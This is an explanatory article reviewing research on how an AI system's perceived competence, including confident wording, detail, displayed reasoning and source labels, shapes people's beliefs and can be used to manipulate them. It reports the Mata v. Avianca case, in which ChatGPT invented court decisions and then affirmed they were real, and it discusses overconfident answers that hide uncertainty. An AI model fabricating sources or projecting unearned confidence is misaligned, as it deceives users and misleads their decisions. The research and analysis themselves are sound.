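# How the perceived competence of AI can be used to persuade and manipulate people

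## Why do people believe a source that seems expert?

Perceived competence is how able and knowledgeable people think a source is, whether or not the source really is. It affects how readily they believe the source. Social psychologists have measured this effect since the mid-twentieth century, at first using newspapers, scientists and official bodies as the sources. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions on almost any subject, and many users consider them knowledgeable. Anyone who controls an LLM, or can make one seem more competent than it is, may be able to use its perceived competence to change what people believe.

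In the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer deferred to a chatbot. Steven Schwartz, who represented a passenger suing an airline over an injury, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it produced court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said it was, and his firm submitted the invented decisions to the court. Schwartz later explained that he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Schwartz had the training to check the citations and could have done so in minutes with a legal database. Instead he relied on ChatGPT's answer and his impression of ChatGPT, though he had seen no argument that the cases existed.

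### Expertise and trustworthiness

Much of the research on source credibility goes back to an experiment in a Yale history class. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students a booklet of four short articles on current disputed questions and varied the source named at the end of each. An article on whether an atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party newspaper, in others. Beforehand, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

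The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions. After subtracting shifts away from an article's position, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards it was 23.0% for trusted names and 6.6% for distrusted names. For the submarine article, the figures were 36% and zero, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Although the name affected whether students accepted an article's conclusion, it didn't affect how well they learned the facts, and they gave about 3.3 correct answers out of four with either kind of name.

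Four weeks later the gap had almost closed, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers still remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source, and so had lost their reason to reject it. The experiment compared trusted sources with distrusted ones and included no neutral source, so it could not establish whether Oppenheimer's name added persuasive force or *Pravda*'s removed it. Hovland and Weiss acknowledged this limit, which a lot of later work shares, and leaned towards the second explanation.

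The study also doesn't isolate the effect of competence. The students rated trustworthiness, but Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed both in what they knew about reactors and in how honestly they were likely to report it. Two years later, Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley separated these in their book *Communication and Persuasion*, and researchers have mostly kept their division. They divided source credibility, or how believable a source is, into expertise (whether the source knows) and trustworthiness (whether it says what it knows). For example, a car dealer may hide a fault that an honest friend would mention but doesn't know about.

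In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that more credible sources were generally more persuasive, though under some conditions credibility reduced persuasion. Dholakia and Sternthal (1977) identified one of these conditions in *Highly Credible Sources*. When people could infer their attitude from their own behaviour, they viewed a position more favourably when its source had low credibility than when its source was highly credible. Self-perception theory offers an explanation: people who have gone along with an unimpressive source cannot attribute their behaviour to the source, so they conclude that they must have agreed all along.

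### When a credential stands in for thinking

By the 1970s, experiments had found that a source's expertise sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes made no difference, and occasionally reduced it. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain all three results with a single variable, elaboration, which is how much careful thought a person gives to the information relevant to an issue. Elaboration varies along a continuum. Near the top, people follow the central route to persuasion. They compare the arguments with what they already know, and their conclusions depend on how good the arguments are. Near the bottom, people follow the peripheral route. They rely on a cue, such as the speaker's credentials, that lets them form a reasonable opinion without examining the arguments.

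Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from the material. The other has not studied and relies on general rules about exams, such as "a" is rarely the correct answer. The second student may be thinking hard, and the rule may even be a decent one, but none of that thinking is about the subject of the exam.

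A source's expertise can enter this process in several ways, and this is how the model accounts for the contradictory results:

- It can replace thinking. A reader with no time or no background accepts the conclusion because an expert reached it.
- It can bias thinking. A reader who is working through ambiguous evidence gives the expert's interpretation the benefit of the doubt.
- It can prompt more thinking. A reader who was undecided about whether to bother concludes that an expert's message deserves attention. Strong arguments then gain from the expert's name, and weak ones suffer from it, because the reader notices that they are weak.

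The best-known test that varied expertise directly is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). In it, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recording that called for a compulsory exam before graduation. Some heard that the proposal came from a class at a local high school, others that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education under a Princeton professor. Some heard strong arguments with statistics, others weak ones based on anecdote and opinion. Some believed the exam might begin the following year, when they would have to take it, while others believed it was ten years away.

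The source's expertise made a reliable difference only among students whom the exam would never affect. Argument quality mattered more among those who might have to take it. The effect of expertise was barely statistically significant, so this result alone would be weak evidence for a general law. Students also rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. They gave 6.8 to the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 to the high-school class, compared with 7.6 to authors with strong arguments and 4.9 to authors with weak ones. The arguments affected how competent the source seemed more than the credential did. An experimenter who wants to separate the effect of seeming expert from the effect of arguing well therefore has to keep the arguments the same.

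People need ability as well as motivation to evaluate a message. A person may care deeply about a medical decision and still be unable to assess the evidence. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) found that people who could recall relevant information used it to criticise a message and changed their opinions little, while those who could not appeared to rely more on available external cues.

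*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 sets of data from about 4,500 people to measure how much more persuasive a credible source is than a non-credible one. Overall, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). It was 0.75 when people had no existing attitude to the topic and knew little about it.

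| What people brought to the message | Advantage of the credible source at once | After a delay (about two weeks on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The largest effect also faded the most, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for attitudes that rest on a cue. Among people who already had an attitude, knowledge made no statistically significant difference. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that a credible source matters most when people are making up their minds for the first time and have little other information. That description fits many of the questions people ask chatbots, although none of the pooled experiments involved a chatbot.

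Some researchers dispute that persuasion has two routes. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had reported that involved readers responded to whether a message gave six arguments or two, and ignored whether the communicator was likable. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since a reader can be impressed by six arguments without following any of them. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that persuasion has a single route, and that "an expert says so" is evidence like any other. In their view, it had seemed different in experiments because the information about the source was usually short and simple, while the arguments were long and difficult. The dispute is useful here because, if a source's word is evidence, one can ask how much belief it ought to produce.

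### How much should an expert's word count?

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Take a listener who is unsure whether a source is competent. A competent source is right 95% of the time. An incompetent one guesses, and is right 50% of the time. The listener gives probability *c* to the source being competent, so *c* is perceived competence written as a number. The source now asserts some claim H. The listener should multiply the odds of H by

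(0.95*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*)) / (0.05*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*)).

The numerator is the chance of hearing "H is true" if H is true, and the denominator is the chance of hearing it if H is false. With *c* = 0.2, the factor is 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4. With *c* = 0.9, it is 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5. A listener who starts out 30% confident in H (odds of 30 to 70) and hears the same assertion, with no argument for it, ends up 38% confident in the first case and 80% confident in the second.

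| Perceived competence (*c*) | Factor | Belief that began at 30% | Belief that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 53% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 80% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 19 | 89% | 16% |

The last column shows why knowledge protects people. Someone who has good reason to give H only a 1% chance ends up at 16% at most, even if they are certain that the source is competent, so they still think H is probably false. They should also trust the source less. If a source with *c* = 0.9 asserts something the listener thought 1% likely, *c* falls to about 0.52 by Bayes' theorem, because guessers make improbable claims more often than experts do. For a listener who gave H a 30% chance, *c* falls only to 0.85. People who know little about a subject are therefore easier to persuade and less able to notice that they should trust the source less.

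Checking has a similar effect. Suppose the 30% listener consults a reference book that is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the source, and the book contradicts H. If the source had raised the listener's belief to 80%, it falls to about 18%. If the source had raised it only to 38%, it falls to 3%. The difference made by perceived competence shrinks from 42 points to 15. If the listener has no way to check, or does not care enough to do so, the full 42-point difference remains. Both the arithmetic and the psychology suggest that seeming expert should matter most among people with little motivation to think about the issue or little knowledge of it, and for claims that nobody can readily check.

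Schwartz did try to check, but he asked the same source. A system that has just made up a court decision is quite likely to confirm that it exists when asked, so its confirmation is almost as likely when the decision is fake as when it is real, and the factor for that answer is close to 1.

People give weight to both the source and the argument, as they should under the model. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) showed 232 professionals invented workplace emails in which one employee advised another, and asked how likely the recipient was to follow the advice. On a scale of 0 to 100, ratings were about 21 points higher for a reliable sender than for an unreliable one, and about 19 points higher for a strong argument than for a weak one. The participants were predicting somebody else's reaction, not reporting a change in their own beliefs, so this is weaker evidence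 about persuasion than it looks. The "reliable" senders were both knowledgeable and helpful, so the 21-point difference cannot be attributed to expertise alone.

### A source that knows and lies

The formula above accounts for a source's competence but leaves out its honesty, the other half of credibility. In the formula, a source is either competent or guessing, and it reports honestly in both cases, so the formula doesn't cover a source that knows the truth and says something else.

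Modelling such a source requires one more number, the probability *h* that it is reporting honestly. Otherwise, suppose it asserts H whatever it knows, because it wants the listener to believe H. The numerator and denominator of the fraction each become *h* times their old value, plus (1 − *h*). With *c* = 0.9 and complete confidence in the source's honesty, the factor is still 9.5. If the listener allows a 10% chance that the source has an agenda, the factor drops to 4.9, and the 30% belief rises to 68% instead of 80%. With a 50% chance of an agenda, it rises only to 43%. Suspicion also limits the effect of further competence. With *h* at 0.9, the belief reaches only 74% even if the listener is certain that the source is competent.

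A listener who considers whether a source knows the answer, but not whether it would tell the truth, in effect sets *h* to 1, assuming that the source is honest. The source's evident ability doesn't justify this assumption. If the source has an agenda, its ability makes matters worse, because a capable liar can choose the falsehoods that the listener is least able to detect.

Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, whether or not the communicator was honest. Manipulation is narrower, covering only influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing their reasoning. Influence through the peripheral route is not necessarily manipulation. A patient who follows a doctor's advice without reading the trials is relying on a cue, and the arithmetic shows that this can be perfectly rational. It becomes manipulation when somebody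 tampers with what the patient relies on, for instance with a false qualification, which inflates *c*, or with a concealed payment from a drug company, which leaves *h* too high. Even a message that is accurate in every sentence can be part of a manipulation, if the communicator chose the sentences to mislead.

A confident tone or a polished layout makes a source seem more competent without stating anything false. Whether using one to win belief counts as manipulation depends on how much the communicator's intent matters. On most accounts, Schwartz was misled but not manipulated, because nobody was trying to get him to believe in those particular court cases.

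### What people expect of machines

People bring expectations to an AI system, and researchers disagree about whether these favor the machine. The communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar proposed that many people apply a machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they assume a machine's output is accurate and objective because a machine made it. The idea builds on the heuristics that Chaiken and others had described for human sources, such as "experts can be trusted". The machine heuristic also has a negative version, in which people assume that machines lack human judgment and so do badly at anything that requires it. The positive version would raise both numbers in the model, because believing a machine is accurate raises *c* and believing it is objective raises *h*. The belief in objectivity is the more dangerous of the two, because a machine with no motives of its own may still serve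 the motives of whoever set it up.

Experiments have found that people sometimes favor advice from algorithms and sometimes favor advice from humans. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people making numerical estimates and forecasts gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Professional forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that after people watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, they often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. People can also discount AI without having seen it fail. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024), people found arguments less persuasive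 when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when they were labeled as coming from a human.

Appreciation and aversion are less contradictory than they sound. Most people in the 2019 experiments had no feedback on how well the algorithm performed, while those who turned against it in the 2015 experiments had seen it make mistakes. A machine might well start with a higher *c* and then lose more of it than a person would for the same visible mistake. Both sets of experiments used systems that produced numbers, which anyone can check once the outcome is known. A chatbot's mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer. The airline's lawyers discovered the ones in Schwartz's filing when they looked for the cases and could not find them.

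## What makes an AI system seem competent?

Americans tend to think highly of what AI can do but are more cautious about the answers it gives them. For its *Public Record* survey, Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, asked nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 how well AI could perform 14 workplace tasks. On research, 75% rated it at least as good as humans. The figure was lowest for service and support, at 44%. The better people thought AI was at a task, the more willing they were to have it involved, but even on tasks such as research, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% for independent experts.

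People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compares how 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults (44% in a repeat survey of the public in September). Different experience may explain part of the gap. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said that a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of the employees. The employees also have a stake in the company's success, which could make them more optimistic. If they are right, though, public opinion of AI's competence still has a long way to rise.

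### What people say about AI's answers

Believing that AI is capable is different from believing a particular answer it gives, and surveys that ask about answers get less favourable responses. For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 US adults in October 2025 and asked users of each source of health information how accurate it was.

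| Source of health information | Extremely or very accurate | Not too or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 4% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 9% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 23% |
| Social media | 7% | 47% |

Most chatbot users rated the health information they got as "somewhat accurate", the middle option. Among those who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of occasional users. A single survey can't show whether regular use builds trust or people who already trust chatbots use them more.

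These ratings leave out people who don't use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults didn't use them in February 2026, and that most of these non-users gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons. The public as a whole may therefore trust chatbots less than the table suggests.

People use chatbots' answers even when they doubt their accuracy. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that by June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. Calling an answer helpful is weaker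 praise than calling it accurate, because an answer can be helpful just for being quick, free and easy to follow.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found that 39% of LLM users said they were becoming too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Poll responses about trust are a poor guide to how people will respond to a chatbot's answer. To learn that, researchers have to show people answers and measure what they believe afterwards.

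### Confident wording and detail

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how the detail and confidence of an AI's response affect people's beliefs. The 304 American participants rated factual claims and statements of opinion on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement). They could not choose 50%, so they had to take a side. After rating each statement, they read an AI response about it and rated the statement again. Each participant did this 24 times, with responses that varied in detail (high or low) and confidence (high, medium or low). Detailed responses had more facts, statistics and citations. The researchers varied confidence by using hedges such as "might" and "possibly", and emphatic phrases such as "clearly" and "without a doubt".

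The experiment distinguished participants who switched sides, such as by going from 40% to 60%, from those who only became surer, such as by going from 70% to 95%. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most overall. Highly confident responses also moved participants towards the AI's position, but persuaded fewer of them to switch sides. An emphatic tone therefore seems to work better on people who already lean towards the AI's position.

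In a surprisingly large number of trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, more often when its response expressed low confidence. Often they had misread which side the AI was on. Some of the advantage of confident wording may therefore come from its clarity rather than from making the AI seem competent.

The effect of detail is also hard to interpret, because facts and citations make a source look well informed but are also reasons to believe what it says. Petty and colleagues raised the same problem about the number of arguments in Chaiken's experiment. To find out whether detail works as a cue, researchers need to add material that makes an answer longer without making it more likely to be right.

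### The gap between perceived and actual accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in an LLM's answers with the model's own confidence. The researchers called the difference the calibration gap. An LLM computes probabilities for the words that could come next, and researchers can use these to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Chatbot users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

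Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with an internal confidence of 60%, and 60 of them are right. If readers think each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the calibration gap is 20 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who gave every answer a 60% chance would be well calibrated but unable to tell which 40 were wrong.

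People overestimated the accuracy of models' answers to both multiple-choice and short-answer questions when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate, which widened the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. Because accuracy did not improve in those cases, they are better evidence than the experiment by Wu and colleagues that the look of an answer can raise its perceived accuracy.

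Changing the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps, and people judged the answers more accurately. The default wording was therefore part of the problem, because it left out information that the model had.

The Pew survey, in which few users called chatbots highly accurate, does not necessarily contradict this result. The survey asked about chatbots in general, while the experiment asked about an answer that people had just read along with its explanation. Someone may doubt chatbots in general and still find each particular answer convincing. The experiment also used models from 2024 or earlier, so if accuracy has since improved faster than users' expectations, the overestimate may be smaller today. The effect of length is less likely to have disappeared, because it comes from how people read.

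### A visible chain of reasoning

Many current LLMs generate a long intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This lets the model do more computation and tends to make its answers more accurate. Chatbots often show users some version of the chain, which may be the full text, a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing".

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing people an AI's chain of thought encourages them to defer to it for bad reasons. A chain of thought may contain sentences in which the system seems to make an assumption, reconsider the evidence and revise its view. According to the paper, careful people think aloud this way, so readers come to see the system as something that can reason and judge, and can then imagine handing a judgment over to it.

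In their account, believing that a system can think isn't enough to produce deference. People know that strangers can think, but few would ask a random one to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that someone knows more or judges better than they do, and AI's reputation leads them to believe this about AI systems. Displayed reasoning then makes relying on the system look justified, because it seems to show how the system reached its answer. It often doesn't show this, and Lack and colleagues cite studies in which the chain of thought failed to describe the process that produced the answer.

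This is a conceptual argument, and the paper says that a displayed chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. The evidence it cites is indirect. In some earlier research, the presence of an explanation made people trust an AI system even when its content was random. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. Neither result is about the long chains of thought that chatbots now display, so how much those chains affect people is an open question.

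Lack and colleagues also recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons, which seems too strong. A chain of thought may be a poor record of how a model reached its answer and still be a good argument for it. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how anyone found it, and a reader who can follow the steps may catch a mistake that the answer alone would have hidden. The danger is greater for readers who cannot follow the steps, because sound reasoning and plausible nonsense may look equally impressive to them. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that they will treat either one as a sign of competence.

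### Hedges that disappear

An AI system can also accidentally make a claim seem more authoritative when it passes on someone else's writing. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this with a version of the telephone game. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that output and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

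One of their texts was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. The researchers tracked 26 pieces of information in it, including names, dates, survey results, two quotations and two hedges. A councilman who had voted against the plan warned that its budget was "likely to increase". On average, only 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text was fairly stable. Names and other basics tended to last, while hedges and supporting details soon disappeared. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost information.

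In a separate study, Ghafouri and Ferrara used texts that expressed different degrees of certainty. As the texts were relayed, they converged on moderate confidence, so a tentative text ended up sounding surer than its author had been, and an emphatic one sounded milder. Human participants read either the originals or the versions relayed through 100 steps. They rated the relayed versions as more credible and more polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

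The test was extreme. Few news stories pass through 100 rewrites, and some loss was inevitable because the instruction asked for "the important parts". The results come from a single model, and the news story contained only two hedges. Still, much of the loss came early, and short chains of rewrites are already common. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which rewrite their sources at least once.

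Relayed texts lose detail yet seem more credible, whereas in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, detail made responses more persuasive. The first study measured how credible people found a text, and the second measured whether it changed their minds. Readers who never saw the original also can't notice that anything is missing. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, students took weeks to stop connecting a claim with its source. An AI summary can remove the source, and the doubts that came with it, before anyone reads the claim.

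### Which cues are worth anything?

A cue is evidence of competence only if competent sources show it more often than incompetent ones. Suppose 90% of people who understand a medical topic can explain it fluently and in detail, compared with 30% of people who don't. By Bayes' theorem, a fluent, detailed explanation triples the odds that the speaker is competent. A listener whose *c* (perceived competence) was 0.5 should raise it to 0.75.

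Now suppose that competent and incompetent systems are equally fluent. Fluency is then no evidence of competence, and *c* should stay at 0.5. A listener who still applies the old rule will raise it to 0.75. In the model from the previous section, a belief that started at 30% should rise to 53% when the source asserts the claim, but this listener's belief rises to 69%. The extra 16 points come entirely from treating fluency as a sign of competence, a habit that made sense with human speakers.

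The cues in these experiments differ in how far they depart from that human pattern:

- **Confident wording and length** cost almost nothing. The company that deploys a chatbot can ask for either with one line of instructions, whatever the quality of the answers. Wording can track accuracy if developers tie it to the model's internal confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, but a user has no way to tell from the text whether they have done so.
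- **Citations and figures** are just as cheap to produce, as the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* showed. Unlike tone, they can expose a false answer, but only if somebody looks them up. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the source.
- **Displayed reasoning** is useful to a reader who can check the steps. For anyone else it is mostly decoration.
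- **A missing hedge** carries no information about how sure the original author was once a text has passed through an AI summary.

A record of correct answers is much harder to fake than cues visible at a glance, provided that the user learned the right answers from another source. Results from tests that the developer didn't design or run are also much harder to fake. Both take more effort to obtain, which is presumably one reason why people rely on the easier cues.

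### Is the reputation earned?

Some of AI's perceived competence is real. Current models outperform most people on many tasks, including writing code, solving mathematical problems and answering exam questions in subjects the user has never studied. Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski to argue that a person may reasonably defer to a source if they can rationally judge that it is more likely than they are to reach the right conclusion. A chatbot now easily meets that standard for many questions. Somebody who accepts its answer may be relying on the wrong cues, such as its length, and still end up better informed.

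Lack and colleagues are sceptical of claims that AI outperforms experts. They cite a systematic review in which very few of the studies claiming better performance than clinicians had a design that could support the claim. But the systems they discuss there were mainly older ones trained on a particular dataset, so the review is weak evidence about current LLMs. Clinicians also aren't always the relevant comparison, because a person who can't get an appointment is choosing between a chatbot and their own guess.

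A model's average accuracy doesn't help a user decide which of its answers to believe. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and a user alone would answer 60 correctly. Deferring to the model every time cuts the user's errors from 40 to 10. If the user has time to check 20 of the answers, but nothing in the text distinguishes the wrong ones, they will catch about two of the ten errors and keep eight. If the wording were a good enough guide to put seven of the errors among those 20, only three would remain. Uniformly confident answers therefore make checking much less effective, even when the model deserves its reputation for accuracy.

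Competence also varies by subject. Lack and colleagues warn that people generalise from a system's success at a narrow task to a broader ability that nobody has demonstrated. A programmer who has seen a chatbot write excellent code might reasonably set *c* at 0.9 for programming. If the programmer then uses the same figure for a question about an obscure local tax rule, where *c* should be 0.2, they will give the answer far too much weight.

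## Does attributing a message to an AI make it more persuasive?

Someone who believes a chatbot's answer may be responding to its arguments, to the chatbot's reputation, or to both. To separate the two, researchers give everyone the same text and vary only the source label, telling a random half of the participants that an AI wrote the text and the other half that a human did. Participants rate how much they agree with the text's claim before and after reading it. If agreement rises by twelve points in the AI group and eight in the human group, the label accounts for the four-point gap.

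Most of these experiments have found that an AI label makes a message no more persuasive than a human label does, and some have found that it makes the message less persuasive. A few have found that it makes the message more persuasive. The results seem to depend more on whether people see the AI as neutral than on how competent they think it is, although hardly any experiments have varied its competence directly.

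### One message, three possible authors

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans on four policy proposals, including geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and paying college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each proposal, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Each participant read one message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, while the rest saw no label. To give the labels the best chance of making a difference, the researchers chose proposals on which few people had firm opinions. Kumkale and colleagues had found that a source's credibility matters most when people lack firm opinions.

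The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than messages with the human label, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate participants thought the message was, how confident they were in their view, or whether they would share the message.

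Of the participants who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the people who didn't believe the label, the human label's lead grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded significantly worse to the AI label than to the human one. It is therefore quite possible that an AI label makes a message slightly less persuasive. It is unlikely to make one more persuasive by more than about two points, at least for messages like these and for public opinion in July 2024, when the participants answered.

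The human label was almost as ineffective. People who thought a policy expert had written the message shifted their views only about one point more than people who saw no label. This fits Hovland and Weiss's suspicion that a trusted source makes a message more persuasive by less than a distrusted source makes it less persuasive. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, so readers could already infer from the text that its author was well informed.

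Perceived competence could still affect persuasion despite this null result, because both labels described an expert. If readers thought the AI and the human equally competent, the two labels should have had the same effect.

### Chatbots that pose as people

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI was about as persuasive when people were told it was an "expert" as when they were told it was an AI, with no significant difference between the two. This was in a conversation, where the supposed source has more chance to matter because people are dealing with it directly. In the study, 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of it. Confidence fell by about 10 points among those who discussed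 a conspiracy theory and by about 5 among the others. Instructing the model to write more like a human made no significant difference either.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of there being no such effects. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the data. Here, the model that predicted the data less well included the label, the writing style and all their interactions with each other and with the type of belief. The figure is evidence against that combination of effects, so it doesn't mean the odds are half a million to one against the label having any effect.

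The "expert" label was also vague about whether the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people who saw it wrote as though they had talked to a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert condition than the AI condition, but the result also held when the researchers counted all dropouts as unpersuaded.

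In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Their 554 participants, from the US and the UK, had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Some knew they were debating their theory with an AI. Others thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. They were all debating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by 13 with a human label. It barely changed in a control group that chatted about the fire department.

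The AI label thus did worse than the names of people with no obvious medical expertise. The size of the gap is less certain because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, but applied no equivalent filter to the AI condition. The remaining human-label group may therefore have been more gullible than the AI-label group. The people removed resembled those kept in age, education and initial belief, but the study did not measure gullibility. The share of participants who ended up rejecting their theory did not differ significantly between the human label (18%) and the AI label (12%).

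*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a false or unsupported political belief with GPT-4o, thinking they were talking to a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. They became less certain of most of the beliefs under all three labels. The human expert label increased the change, but the ChatGPT label did not. People apparently gave ChatGPT no more credit than they gave a layperson, despite its reputation for knowing a great deal.

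### Why argue with a machine?

Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would be more persuasive than the human one. People often resist a message because they feel pressured or because conceding would embarrass them, and both reactions should be weaker towards a machine. Four preregistered experiments with 2,061 people also provided evidence for the prediction. Participants read messages that opposed their own views on potentially polarising issues. They thought an AI source was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than a human source, and they were more receptive to its messages. The evidence that their attitudes changed too was only preliminary.

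*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports stronger results from experiments by Tomaino and Jung. Participants talked with what they thought was either a chatbot or another participant about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

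The AI's arguments met less resistance because participants doubted that an AI could change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. When a person disagrees with us, we tend to defend our view partly in the hope of winning them over. Participants saw little point in doing this with an AI, so they produced fewer objections.

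None of this requires people to think the AI is competent. A person could believe a chatbot has no real opinions and still drift towards its position because arguing with it seems pointless. Knowledge would protect such a person less than usual, because they wouldn't bother to use it to object.

The effect may be limited to subjects on which people don't much mind losing an argument, such as exercise times. Ballot and colleagues also measured how much their participants had argued back, even if only in their heads, and found no significant difference between the labels. People who have opposed a vaccine for years may want to defend their position whether or not the other side can change its mind.

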